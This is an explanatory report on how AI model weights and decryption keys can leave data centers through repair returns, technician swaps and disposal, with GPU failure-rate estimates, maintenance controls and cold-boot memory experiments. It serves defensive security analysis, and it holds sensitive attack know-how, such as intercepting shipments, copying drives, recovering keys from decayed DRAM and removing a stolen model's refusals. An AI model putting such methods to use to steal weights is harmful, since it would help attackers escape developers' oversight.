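# Hardware repair, returns and disposal as ways AI model weights can leak

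## How weights and keys leave a data center on hardware

An artificial intelligence model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Companies that keep their models private store the weights in data centers, behind access controls and network monitoring. The weights are physically stored on drives and memory chips. When these parts fail or wear out, they may go back to vendors for repair or on to resellers and scrap dealers. If a part still holds readable data when it leaves the data center, the data leave with it, and network controls cannot prevent this. *Data remanence* is the security term for data that someone can still recover after deletion, erasure or loss of power. *Sanitization* is any process that makes such recovery infeasible for a given level of effort.

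Thieves want model weights because running a model costs far less than making one. In its report on securing model weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model at less than half a cent. A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring the online service no longer matters once someone runs the model independently, and that a thief can train away the model's refusals. The thief still needs some skill and may have to work out the model's architecture, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles.

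Keys are also worth stealing. A key is a secret number that decrypts stored data or proves a machine's identity, and is typically 32 bytes long. A large model's weights take up about a terabyte, roughly thirty billion times as much, so a piece of leftover memory too small to hold a useful part of the model can still hold the key that decrypts all of it. That key is useless, though, without access to the encrypted data.

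### Where the copies are

The weights of a model in service are usually loaded from storage servers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes object storage as the backbone of an AI data center: a large pool of drives from which the compute servers fetch what they need. Training adds more copies, because the software frequently saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which a run can resume after a fault. The weights pass from the pool to a compute server, which has its own solid-state drives (SSDs, which store data on flash chips), working memory (DRAM, or host memory) and several graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor. HBM holds the weights while the model runs.

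Operators have a strong reason to keep a copy of a model at every stage between storage and the accelerators. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that loading a model into the accelerators takes about 2,560 seconds from object storage and about 5 seconds from DRAM. In that comparison, caching in each server's own DRAM took eight times the model's size, since every server fetched and kept the whole model, while a shared memory pool needed only one copy. *ServerlessLLM* (2024), a design for serving many models on demand, stores models in the memory and drive space of GPU servers, much of which otherwise goes unused. *Enabling Efficient Serverless Inference Serving for LLM* (2024) describes the resulting order, with SSDs for long-term storage, DRAM as an intermediate cache, and GPU memory last. The security drawback is that each server still receives and holds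 its own copy of the weights, as *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes.

Some copies of the weights are made automatically. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed the startup of a 16 GB model and found no real difference between network and local storage, because the operating system had kept the weights in host memory after the first read. The difference appeared only after the experimenters flushed that memory, a step *Breaking the Ice* (2026) also used to measure loading from SSDs. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving the weights of inactive models in GPU memory in case they are needed again soon. A list of the servers running a model will therefore miss some of the places where its weights are stored. RAND also mentions copies that staff forget, such as old checkpoints and a researcher's temporary duplicate. The serving papers describe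 research systems and one vendor's product, and the developers of the most valuable models may load weights differently, but slow loading costs them money too.

SSDs and hard disks keep their contents when the power goes off, while volatile memory such as DRAM and HBM loses them, though not always immediately. Keys are stored in both types of memory. A server that decrypts its drives in software keeps the key in DRAM while it runs, whereas a security chip on the motherboard, such as a Trusted Platform Module, stores keys permanently. A self-encrypting drive generates its own key and stores it internally, so the encrypted data and the key leave the building together. The data's security then depends on how well the drive protects the key.

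### How much fits on one part

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 TB. A 7.68 TB SSD, a common size in servers, can hold seven complete copies. Eight GPUs running the model together need to hold only one copy between them, or about 125 GB each. At two bytes per parameter, the drive can hold three copies and each GPU needs to hold about 250 GB.

| Part | What one part can hold of the 1 TB model | After power-off |
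|---|---|---|
| Drive in a storage server | Whole checkpoints, or pieces of files spread over many drives | Data remain |
| Local SSD, 7.68 TB | Up to seven whole copies | Data remain |
| Host memory module, 64 GB | About 6%, in scattered pieces; keys in use | Data fade, not always at once |
| GPU in a group of eight | One shard, about 125 GB | Data fade, not always at once |
| Security chip on the motherboard | Keys only | Data remain |

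The local SSD stands out because it is small, fails or wears out like any other drive, and can hold a whole model. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. This is reasonable for copying over a network, where a terabyte of outgoing traffic is conspicuous, but size gives no protection against someone carrying out or mailing a drive. Not every SSD holds a whole model, however. The test server in *Breaking the Ice* spread one volume over four mirrored drives, and a single drive from such a server may hold only part of a large file.

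### What one shard is worth

A shard is the part of a model's weights that one GPU or drive holds. Its value to a thief depends on how the engineers divided the model.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, say 80, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weight matrices. Engineers can split the model by layer, with layers 1 to 10 on the first GPU, 11 to 20 on the second, and so on. Each GPU's share of the model, or shard, then contains complete, working layers. A thief who has the first shard can run its layers, study what they do, and read the dimensions of the matrices, which reveal much of the architecture. But layer 10 outputs intermediate numbers, not text. To get a usable model, the thief would have to train the other 70 layers. The stolen layers might reduce the cost of that training by some unknown amount.

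The alternative is to split every layer across all eight GPUs. Suppose a layer computes *y* = *xW*, where *x* is the input and *W* is a matrix of weights. The engineers cut *W* into eight blocks of columns, *W*₁ to *W*₈, and GPU number *i* computes *xW*ᵢ, which is one eighth of the entries of *y*. They cut the next matrix into blocks of rows. Each GPU multiplies its eighth of the entries by its block of rows, and the GPUs add up the eight partial results. A thief with one shard has an eighth of every matrix and no complete layer. If the thief runs the shard alone, the sums lack seven of their eight terms from the start, and the errors feed into every later layer. The thief can still learn the number of layers and some of their dimensions. The thief could also treat the shard as a model that has lost seven-eighths of its width and try to retrain it, but that would probably take almost as much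 work as training a small model from scratch.

So a shard from a model split by layer looks like the more useful of the two, but this is inferred from arithmetic, not from an experiment. When RAND discussed attackers who reconstruct weights from a model's answers, it left open whether part of the weights would help an attacker at all.

A single drive may hold a whole model or only part of it. An SSD that caches weights for serving may hold a complete copy even when the model runs in eight pieces, whereas a training run may save each GPU's piece on a drive in that GPU's own server.

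### The three exits

A *repair return*, often called an RMA in the industry, sends a failed part to its vendor for repair, replacement or credit. A technician removes the part, warehouse staff pack it, a carrier transports it, and the vendor's depot or a subcontractor tests it. The owner can't observe the part after it leaves the loading dock. If the vendor sends a different unit as the replacement, the original never comes back, and others can keep it indefinitely. The owner also can't erase a drive that no longer responds to commands, though a laboratory may still be able to read its flash chips directly. The weights on the part are likely to be current, because it was in service until it broke. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in the largest AI data centers occur daily, sometimes hourly, so parts constantly leave this way.

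A depot also receives parts from many servers, so someone there might be able to combine shards from different ones. A developer may run hundreds of copies of the same model, all split the same way. If each part held one of the eight shards at random, in readable form and from the same version of the model, a collector would need on average 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 22 parts, to complete the set. The readability condition is hard to meet for GPUs, because HBM is volatile.

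The second and least formal exit is the swap by a technician. An employee, or a contractor of the vendor or the building's operator, pulls a part, fits a spare and puts the old part on a cart or a shelf. The swap takes minutes, but the old part may then wait for hours or days until someone decides whether to repair or destroy it. Meanwhile, the technician or anyone else with access to the room can take it or exchange it for a dead part of the same model. RAND notes that maintenance or cleaning staff need only access to the room, not a connection with the sensitive system. The defense is a *chain of custody*, a record of who held the part at each moment from removal to destruction or resale. Without a record that includes serial numbers, nobody can confirm that the shredded drive is the one removed from the server.

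Even a short gap in that record can be long enough for someone to copy a drive and send the original on to its proper destination. The four SSDs in *Breaking the Ice* together delivered 25 GB per second, or roughly 6 GB per second each. At that rate, copying the 1 TB model takes less than three minutes and copying the full 7.68 TB takes about twenty, provided the second drive can write as quickly.

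Equipment retired for resale or scrap passes through the most hands: the owner's staff, a disposal company, perhaps its subcontractors, then brokers and a final buyer. It may sit in storage for weeks or months before a sale, and the buyer keeps it for good. HOBI's *The AI Hardware Refresh Wave* claims that organizations are now retiring GPUs and other AI processors in large numbers for the first time, and that training hardware often has weights and checkpoints on attached storage. HOBI sells disposal services, so it benefits from such warnings, but the papers on local caching make its claim about storage plausible.

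Rising resale prices can quickly make discarded hardware worth selling instead of shredding. TechSpot's *72 sticks of server RAM were headed for the trash* describes memory modules that averaged around $29 apiece in mid-2025 but later rose to nearly $280 each, making the 72 worth $20,000. Memory modules are less of a worry than drives because they lose their data without power.

Retired machines may contain only old models, whose commercial value has shrunk. Nevo responded to a similar point by saying that he worried most about abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

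Guo and Tomlinson's draft groups threats under fourteen headings, including insiders, the supply chain and GPU memory that isn't cleared between users. None covers parts that leave the data center for repair or disposal.

### Who might be waiting at the other end

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity". OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts, and OC3 crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders. OC4 covers standard operations by the leading state services, and OC5 covers their top-priority operations. Hardware that leaves a building needs different defenses against attackers at the bottom of this scale than against those at the top.

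An opportunist buys a used drive and looks at what is on it, which takes little skill. A researcher at the security company Rapid7 (2019) bought 85 used devices, including computers, phones and flash drives, and searched them for personal data with simple scripts. Two had been properly erased and three were encrypted. These were mostly consumer devices, and a large data center should do better, but the experiment shows what a buyer without a target or a budget can find. Such a buyer cannot choose whose drive they get, repair a dead one, or read one that uses sound encryption. Finding a complete, unencrypted model would still make for a serious leak, because the buyer could sell it or post it online without ever running it.

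A state intelligence service can pick a developer, find out which carrier collects its failed parts, open a shipment, copy the drives and reseal the box. It can also bribe or extort a depot worker, or place its own person in the job. The best precedent is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program. RAND repeats a Yahoo News report that the operation set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, and attacked five vendors in preparation. Stuxnet brought malicious code in rather than taking data out, but it also exploited trust in the people who service equipment. A state service also has laboratories where it can read flash chips from a dead drive and try to extract a key from hardware that would defeat any ordinary buyer.

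The number of people who handle a part matters as much as how trustworthy each of them is. Nevo gave the example of 50 employees with permission to read the weights. If each has a 98% chance of staying honest, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The same calculation applies to the packers, drivers and testers who handle unencrypted drives, as long as each of them could recognize and copy what is on the drives. It assumes that their decisions are independent, and the 98% is only illustrative. But encryption removes most of these people from the calculation, while better vetting only raises the chance that each one stays honest.

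The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed much more about what is feasible for the most capable attackers (OC4 and OC5), such as state services, than for weaker ones, such as opportunists. They also disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and recruiting people, the methods most relevant to leaks through hardware.

### The public record

As of October 2026, a brief search of the web and the news found no public case of model weights lost through hardware repair or disposal, but it could have missed one. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both spread as files online. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) describes a more recent incident, which involved unauthorized online access to a model, not lost hardware.

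The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, chiefly because this kind of loss is hard to notice. Copying weights over a network may leave traces in the owner's logs, but reading a discarded drive at home leaves none, and the owner no longer has the drive to examine. An owner who did find out might keep it quiet. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. If HOBI is right about the timing, AI hardware has also only begun to leave data centers in large numbers, so cases have had little time to accumulate.

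Suppose, for illustration, that one loss in twenty becomes public. The probability that ten losses would produce no public report is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Losses to opportunists should become public more often, because opportunists gain by selling or publishing what they find. The lack of reported cases is therefore some evidence against the idea that used drives containing leading models are already circulating widely. It is almost no evidence against theft by a state service, which would copy the weights, use them in private and send the drive on.

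## Failed GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 training run and the repair return

The number of parts that leave an AI data center for repair depends on how often they fail, and few companies publish their failure rates. But Meta released a failure log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The job used up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Planned work, such as firmware upgrades, accounted for 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected.

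Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory (HBM). Four smaller categories also involve GPUs: 19 faults in the memory on the processor chip, 17 in the GPU's system processor, 6 cases of silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) and 6 problems with thermal contact or sensors. Together, these GPU problems account for 268 interruptions, or 64%. The paper reports 58.7% because it lists the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts in its table add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage.

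If all 16,384 GPUs ran for all 54 days, they accumulated about 2,424 GPU-years (16,384 × 54 / 365). The 268 GPU-related interruptions then work out to 0.11 per GPU per year. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 such interruptions a year, or 30 a day. HBM failures would cause about 3,000 of them, or eight a day.

A GPU from this run would have been of little use to a thief, even if its memory were still readable. Meta's engineers divided the model into 16 groups of layers and split each layer across eight GPUs, so each GPU held one of 128 pieces. At two bytes per parameter, a piece is about 6.3 GB, less than 1% of the model. Training also changes the weights at every step, so pieces from GPUs that failed in different weeks come from different versions of the model. By contrast, a GPU that serves a finished model may hold an eighth of it, and those weights stay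 the same for months.

### Interruptions and replaced parts

An interruption means that training stopped, which can happen without anyone removing a GPU. In a job like Meta's, one failed GPU can force thousands of others to restart, and the fault often clears without a repair. HBM has error-correcting codes that can correct a single flipped bit but not every larger error. According to *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), after an error that the codes cannot correct, the GPU's driver can close off the bad region of memory. The program using that region ends, and a new program can run on the rest.

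Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and that restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs. Both figures include software and network failures, so they are only a rough guide to GPU faults. If they did apply to Meta's GPU faults, and every fault that a restart didn't fix led to a new GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would replace between 3,000 and 8,500 a year. Even the lower number may be too high, because resetting a GPU or rebooting its server clears many of the remaining faults.

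Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists remedies for GPU faults. Lablup, an infrastructure software company, helped run a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, a newer model than the H100. A contained memory error requires only restarting the program. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, need a GPU reset, and a GPU that loses its connection to its server needs a reboot. Over 55 days in late 2025, the operators found 13 GPU hardware failures. Three of them occurred in one server, on October 20, November 9 and November 29.

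The GPU replacement that Lablup described was in a different server, and no error code preceded it. That GPU had moved 254 memory rows to spare rows before the server stopped detecting it. One replacement in 55 days equals 1.3% of GPUs a year, but a single event is far too little to establish a rate.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a similar figure for a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, NVIDIA's data-center GPU from two generations before the H100. The operators recorded 58 incidents in a year. Eight of these required a new device: five processors, two network cards and one GPU, or 0.8% of the GPUs.

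### Failure rates on newer hardware

Meta later published figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The rate calculated from the Llama 3 log is 3.8, counting eight GPUs to a server. In the later job, HBM was the most common cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions, and faulty GPU computation had dropped to fourth, with 50.

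HBM rose to the top of this ranking because other GPU faults became much rarer, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixing particular failure modes and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. The rates don't suggest that HBM has become less reliable. Assuming eight GPUs per server again, the newer job had about 2.4 HBM interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, against 3.0 during the Llama 3 run.

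| Cluster | GPU failures per 100 GPUs a year | GPU replacements per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 GPUs | 11 | Not reported |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 4 to 6 | Not reported |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 | About 1, from one case |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 GPUs | Not comparable | 0.8, from one case |

The second row gives a range because the category "PCIe device" mixes GPUs with drives. The clusters also define failure differently, so the table supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. A site of 100,000 GPUs probably replaces between several hundred and several thousand a year.

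Scaling up failure rates from smaller clusters also introduces error. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure of some kind every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Scaling up their rate for 32,000 GPUs would give only 29 a day.

By contrast, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, based on 855 days of error logs from Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. But that comparison covers the older A40 and A100 models, which were busy only about half the time or less. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s with 96 GB as on A100s with 40 GB, perhaps because the H100s have more memory that can fail.

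IBM's experience suggests heavier use of vendor repair. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many cases required vendor involvement. If those rates are percentages of servers, a site with 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

Drives deserve as much attention as GPUs because they keep their contents. SSDs caused 3 interruptions in the Llama 3 log and 30 in the newer one. At the newer rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 460 SSD interruptions a year. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put SSDs into a read-only state. The owner can't overwrite a drive in that state, but someone may still be able to copy it.

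Neither log includes every failed drive, because both record only faults that interrupted training. Llama 3's storage system had 7,500 servers full of SSDs, and a system of that size normally keeps working when a drive fails.

### The path of a failed GPU

To diagnose a faulty GPU before returning it, the operator takes the server out of service and tries a restart, a reset and a reboot. If the fault persists or recurs, the operator considers replacing the GPU. On Delta, engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to swap a bad memory row for a spare one. According to Lablup, NVIDIA's threshold for replacing a GPU is eight uncorrectable errors of this kind in one memory bank.

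This is also the last good opportunity to erase data. As long as the server starts and detects its parts, software can overwrite the drives and the GPU memory. The server no longer detected the B200 that Lablup's operators replaced, so no program running there could have accessed that GPU's memory.

Removing a GPU cuts its power, and the contents of its HBM begin to fade. H100s in large servers sit on a shared baseboard. In Dell's replacement instructions, the technician slides out the tray that holds the baseboard, unscrews the failed GPU at its four corners and lifts it out with its heatsink as a single part. For replacing the whole baseboard, Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard* requires a trained technician, two people and a lifting device that can support 181 kg, so one person could not hide a baseboard the way they could hide a drive.

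The service manual for NVIDIA's own H100 server, the DGX H100, has chapters on replacing the cache drives, boot drives, memory modules, network cards and Trusted Platform Module, but not the GPUs. This suggests that customers replace the smaller parts themselves and leave the GPUs to a technician from NVIDIA or a partner. If so, an operator that wants only its own staff to work on its GPUs would need a different arrangement with the vendor.

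The failed part then waits for shipment. NVIDIA requires customers to get an RMA number for any system or component they return, and to install only replacements it supplies. The number links the part to the customer's support case and helps the owner track the shipment, but people along the route may also learn from it that the box comes from an AI developer. When Lenovo asks for a part back, it tells customers to follow its packaging instructions and to leave the lifting handles on any baseboard they return.

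At the depot, technicians typically power up the part, reproduce the fault and decide whether a repair is worthwhile. They may repair the board and send it to another customer as a replacement. Otherwise the vendor may strip it for components or send it to a recycler. The original owner often learns only that the vendor has closed the case. The owner should assume that strangers will run the part again, and remove whatever data it can before shipping it.

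### Contracts that let customers keep failed parts

In a warranty replacement, the vendor usually supplies a working part and expects the broken one back, partly to study the fault and partly to recover the broken part's value. A customer that keeps the broken part may have to pay for the new one.

Drive-retention contracts remove this charge for storage. For an extra fee, the customer gets a replacement drive and can keep or destroy the failed one. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services User Guide* lists a Media Retention Service, on-site engineers and spare parts kept at the customer's site. "Media" here normally means drives, so an operator that wants to keep failed GPUs, memory modules or baseboards needs a contract that names them. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise offer options for keeping failed components other than drives, but whether an option covers a particular GPU baseboard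 depends on its terms.

Price helps explain why drives get this treatment more readily than GPUs. The Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) says NVIDIA GPUs normally come with a three-year warranty and that the company usually replaces defective ones. It also puts the Chinese price of a server with eight B200s above 3 million yuan (about $418,000), or about $52,000 per GPU if the whole price is attributed to the GPUs. At that price, giving up the replacements for 3,000 failed GPUs a year would cost about $157 million. Smuggling inflates Chinese prices, so the true cost would be lower, but a fraction of that amount would still buy many drives.

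After the warranty expires, the vendor no longer has a claim to the failed GPU. The owner can destroy it without losing a free replacement, or sell it, in which case it goes to a buyer instead of a repair depot.

### Statements of volatility and the chips that keep keys

An operator can erase only the memory it knows about. To help with this, server makers publish a *statement of volatility*, which lists the memory chips in a given server model. A typical entry gives a chip's location, type and size, whether it keeps data without power, what it stores, whether users or software can write to it, and how to clear it. Military and other government buyers use these documents to decide which parts may leave a secure site.

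The statement describes only a standard configuration, so an added network card or GPU baseboard may need a separate statement from its own manufacturer. Clearing instructions usually assume a working board. The statement is also the manufacturer's own description, not a test of what data remains after someone follows the instructions.

Most of the chips on these lists matter only for the keys and credentials they can hold. The table gives typical contents.

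| Chip | What it can hold without power | What a thief might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Administrator accounts, passwords or their hashes, private keys, network addresses, logs | Remote control of other servers that use the same credentials |
| Network card | Firmware, hardware addresses, start-up settings, sometimes a password for network storage | A map of the network, possibly access to stored data |
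| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Keys that identify the server or unlock its drives | The drives' contents, if the drives and motherboard travel together |
| GPU configuration memory | Firmware, serial number, settings, error history | Little beyond the GPU's identity and history |

The management controller is probably the most serious of these. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart, reinstall and monitor a server remotely, even when the main processor is off. If an operator uses one administrator password for 12,500 servers, a single motherboard returned for repair could expose the password for all of them, and the operator would have to change it on every server. With separate credentials for each server, the motherboard would expose only those of a machine that has already left service. A thief would still need a way into the management network,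 which operators usually keep separate from the internet.

A TPM is much harder to read because it is designed never to release its most important keys. But some servers use the TPM to unlock their drives automatically at startup, without a password. If such a server goes to a depot whole, whoever switches it on may get an unlocked disk without extracting any key. Returning the drive and the TPM by separate routes is safer, because a depot that receives the drive without the TPM gets only encrypted data.

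Recent NVIDIA GPUs also contain a secret identity key that lets software verify that a GPU is genuine. This key doesn't decrypt weights, but a GPU could use it to obtain decryption keys if an operator's key server released them to every GPU whose serial number it recognized. The operator should remove a GPU's serial number from the server's list when the GPU leaves the building, even if it appears to have failed, because a repair depot may get it working again.

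Such chips regularly leave the site because hardware fails. The Llama 3 log lists seven interruptions caused by network cards, and the same rate would produce about 290 a year at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Two of the eight devices replaced in *DumpsterCluster* were also network cards.

### Technicians and the rules for maintenance

A vendor's technician replacing a network card can often reach the server's drives too, and could take one and leave a dead drive in the returns box. Counting the drives in the box wouldn't reveal the swap. To catch it, the operator has to compare the serial numbers in the server's own inventory from before the repair, on the label of the removed part, and on the receipt from the vendor or destruction company.

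Drives also go missing when no technician is involved. In 2009, thieves took dozens of unencrypted hard drives from a data closet in a building that the health insurer BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee was moving out of.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, sets out what a careful operator should do. US federal agencies must apply controls from it, and private companies may choose to. Its maintenance chapter, *MA*, contains two controls that deal directly with repairs.

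MA-2 requires the organization to schedule and document all repairs, review the records, and approve and monitor the work, whether on site or elsewhere. A designated person must explicitly approve the removal of any component for off-site repair or replacement, and the organization must sanitize the associated media before removal. After the repair, it must check that any security controls that might have been affected still work. NIST suggests recording the date and time, the names of the people who did the work and of their escort, and the parts they removed or replaced.

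The sanitization rule in MA-2 lets each organization specify which information it must remove. A developer that lists customer records but forgets model weights or the management controller's passwords could comply with the rule and still send them out with the hardware. The rule also assumes that sanitization is possible. A dead SSD may be impossible to sanitize, in which case an operator following the rule has to keep the drive.

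MA-5 requires the organization to keep a list of authorized maintenance companies or personnel and to check that anyone working without an escort has the necessary access rights. For everyone else, the organization must appoint a supervisor who has those rights and enough technical competence to notice if someone removes the wrong part, such as a boot drive instead of a fan module.

A stricter addition, MA-5(1), applies to technicians who lack the required clearance or are not US citizens. Before they begin, staff must sanitize all volatile memory and remove or disconnect all non-volatile storage and secure it. If that is impossible for some component, the organization needs an alternative safeguard. An AI developer could apply the same rule to every outside technician. Each visit would take longer because someone has to pull the drives first, and the technician could still reach small chips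 soldered to the motherboard, which is another reason to give each server its own credentials.

An escort and a list of serial numbers will stop most opportunists from pocketing a drive. They do less against an authorized technician recruited by an intelligence agency, and nothing against theft at the vendor's depot, where the escort does not go.

### Independent repair of restricted GPUs in China

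The Reuters report of July 2025 is strong evidence that a failed GPU can still be useful outside NVIDIA's own repair system. US export rules have barred sales of the H100 and A100 to China since September 2022, and NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace them there. According to two repair companies in Shenzhen, around a dozen small firms now repair these GPUs.

One of these companies had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. It says it now handles up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and its advertising shows a test room with space for 256 servers. The other claims to handle up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a GPU's original price. According to BNN Bloomberg, the services include software testing, circuit board repair, GPU memory diagnosis and repair, and replacing broken parts.

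The numbers come from unnamed businesses that benefit from appearing busy. Still, 700 a month would be 8,400 GPUs a year from two firms, about as many as the highest estimate above for replacements at a site with 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's spokesperson called using restricted products without its approved support a "nonstarter", both technically and economically, but that is hard to reconcile with customers continuing to pay for repairs.

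This trade also gives broken GPUs resale value. A board that a Western operator has written off could be worth shipping to Shenzhen if the repair costs a tenth of what the GPU sold for, so a scrap dealer who knows this has a reason not to shred it. Any weights in HBM would almost certainly be gone by the time the board arrived. The small non-volatile chips would keep their contents, and the repair firm would have the equipment to power them up. However, repairing a board takes different skills from extracting a protected key, and the Reuters report describes no attempt to recover a previous owner's data.

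## The cold-boot experiments on DRAM

DRAM takes time to lose its contents without power, and since 2008 several groups have measured how long. Owners often overlook this delay and treat a memory module as harmless once it is out of the server.

### How a memory cell loses its bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. In some cells a charged capacitor means 1, and in others it means 0. The charge leaks away constantly, so the computer has to *refresh* each cell by reading its value and writing it back before it fades. *Cold Boot Attacken auf DDR2 und DDR3* (Lindenlauf, 2015) gives the usual refresh interval as 64 milliseconds up to 85 °C and 32 milliseconds between 85 and 95 °C.

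That interval is short enough for the leakiest cells in the hottest conditions, because a computer can't tolerate even rare memory errors. Most cells hold their charge for much longer (*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, 2023). Without power, nearly every cell eventually decays to its empty state. If the data had equal numbers of 1s and 0s, about half of the cells were already in that state and still show the right value. About 50% of the bits in a completely decayed module are therefore wrong, which is no better than guessing.

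Cold slows the loss because fewer electrons have enough energy to escape. In a 1978 experiment, a DRAM chip in liquid nitrogen kept all of its data for a week without a refresh.

### The 2008 measurements

In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) used this effect for what they called a *cold boot attack*, in which an attacker restarts a computer after a power cut, or moves its memory to another computer, and reads what remains. They tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007, with three generations of memory (SDRAM, DDR and DDR2). At normal operating temperatures of about 25 to 44 °C, the memory modules took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose all their data. Newer memory tended to lose data faster.

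They then cooled four of the machines' modules to about −50 °C with an ordinary spray duster before cutting the power.

| Memory and year of machine | Time without power | Wrong bits, operating temperature | Wrong bits, −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

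A module from the oldest machine spent an hour in liquid nitrogen, outside any computer, and came back with 0.17% of its bits wrong.

Even a few errors would normally make an encryption key useless. If 10% of the 1s in a 256-bit key have turned to 0s, a thief who simply tried similar keys would have more than 2⁵⁶ candidates to test. But for speed, encryption software usually also stores a *key schedule*, a longer series of values computed from the key. With AES, the most common cipher, a 128-bit key expands into 11 linked "round keys" that take up 176 bytes. An error in one round key makes it inconsistent with its neighbors, so a program can search for the original key that best fits the damaged schedule.

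Halderman and colleagues' program found a 128-bit key in a fraction of a second when 15% of the charged cells had lost their charge. It found about half of the keys within 30 seconds when 30% had. Errors occur only in charged cells, so 30% of those cells corresponds to about 15% of all bits.

The group recovered keys from five disk-encryption products: BitLocker, FileVault, TrueCrypt, dm-crypt and Loop-AES. The recovered FileVault, TrueCrypt and dm-crypt keys contained no bit errors, so error correction mattered less in these tests than it would in a slower theft. When BitLocker relied only on a Trusted Platform Module to unlock the disk, it was vulnerable even on a machine that had been off for a long time, because switching the machine on loads the key into memory before anyone logs in. A login screen therefore won't protect a server that unlocks its own drives.

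Weights have no key schedule that a thief could use to correct errors. If 0.1% of bits are wrong, about 1.6% of 16-bit weights contain an error (1 − 0.999¹⁶). Some of those errors would turn a small number into an enormous one and ruin the model's output, though a thief could find such values and set them to zero. If 10% of bits are wrong, 81% of the weights contain an error. None of these experiments tested this on a model, but the arithmetic suggests that decayed memory threatens keys much more than weights.

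Overwriting memory is one defense. Software can erase keys it no longer needs, but it can't erase the key for a disk that is still in use. Most servers have error-correcting memory, which their firmware overwrites completely at startup to avoid false errors. *Dataplant* (2019) describes an industry mechanism that clears memory at shutdown, or at the next startup if the last shutdown was not clean.

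All of these measures fail if someone cuts the power and moves the module to a machine that doesn't overwrite it. Kicksecure's *Cold Boot Attack Defense* reports that researchers in 2018 bypassed overwriting at startup by altering the chip that stores the firmware's settings. *CODIC* (2021) proposes a DRAM chip that deletes its own contents whenever it receives power. This would protect a module in any machine, but it is a research design.

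### Scrambling and encryption

The next generations of memory, DDR3 and DDR4, at first seemed to resist the attack. Processors had begun to *scramble* data by combining it with a stream of pseudo-random bits before writing it to memory, and to unscramble it when reading it back. *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, 2017) explains that engineers introduced scrambling to avoid long runs of identical bits, which cause surges of current and noise on the connection to the memory. Later versions changed the stream at each restart, which also obscured the contents, and several attempts to repeat the 2008 results on scrambled memory failed.

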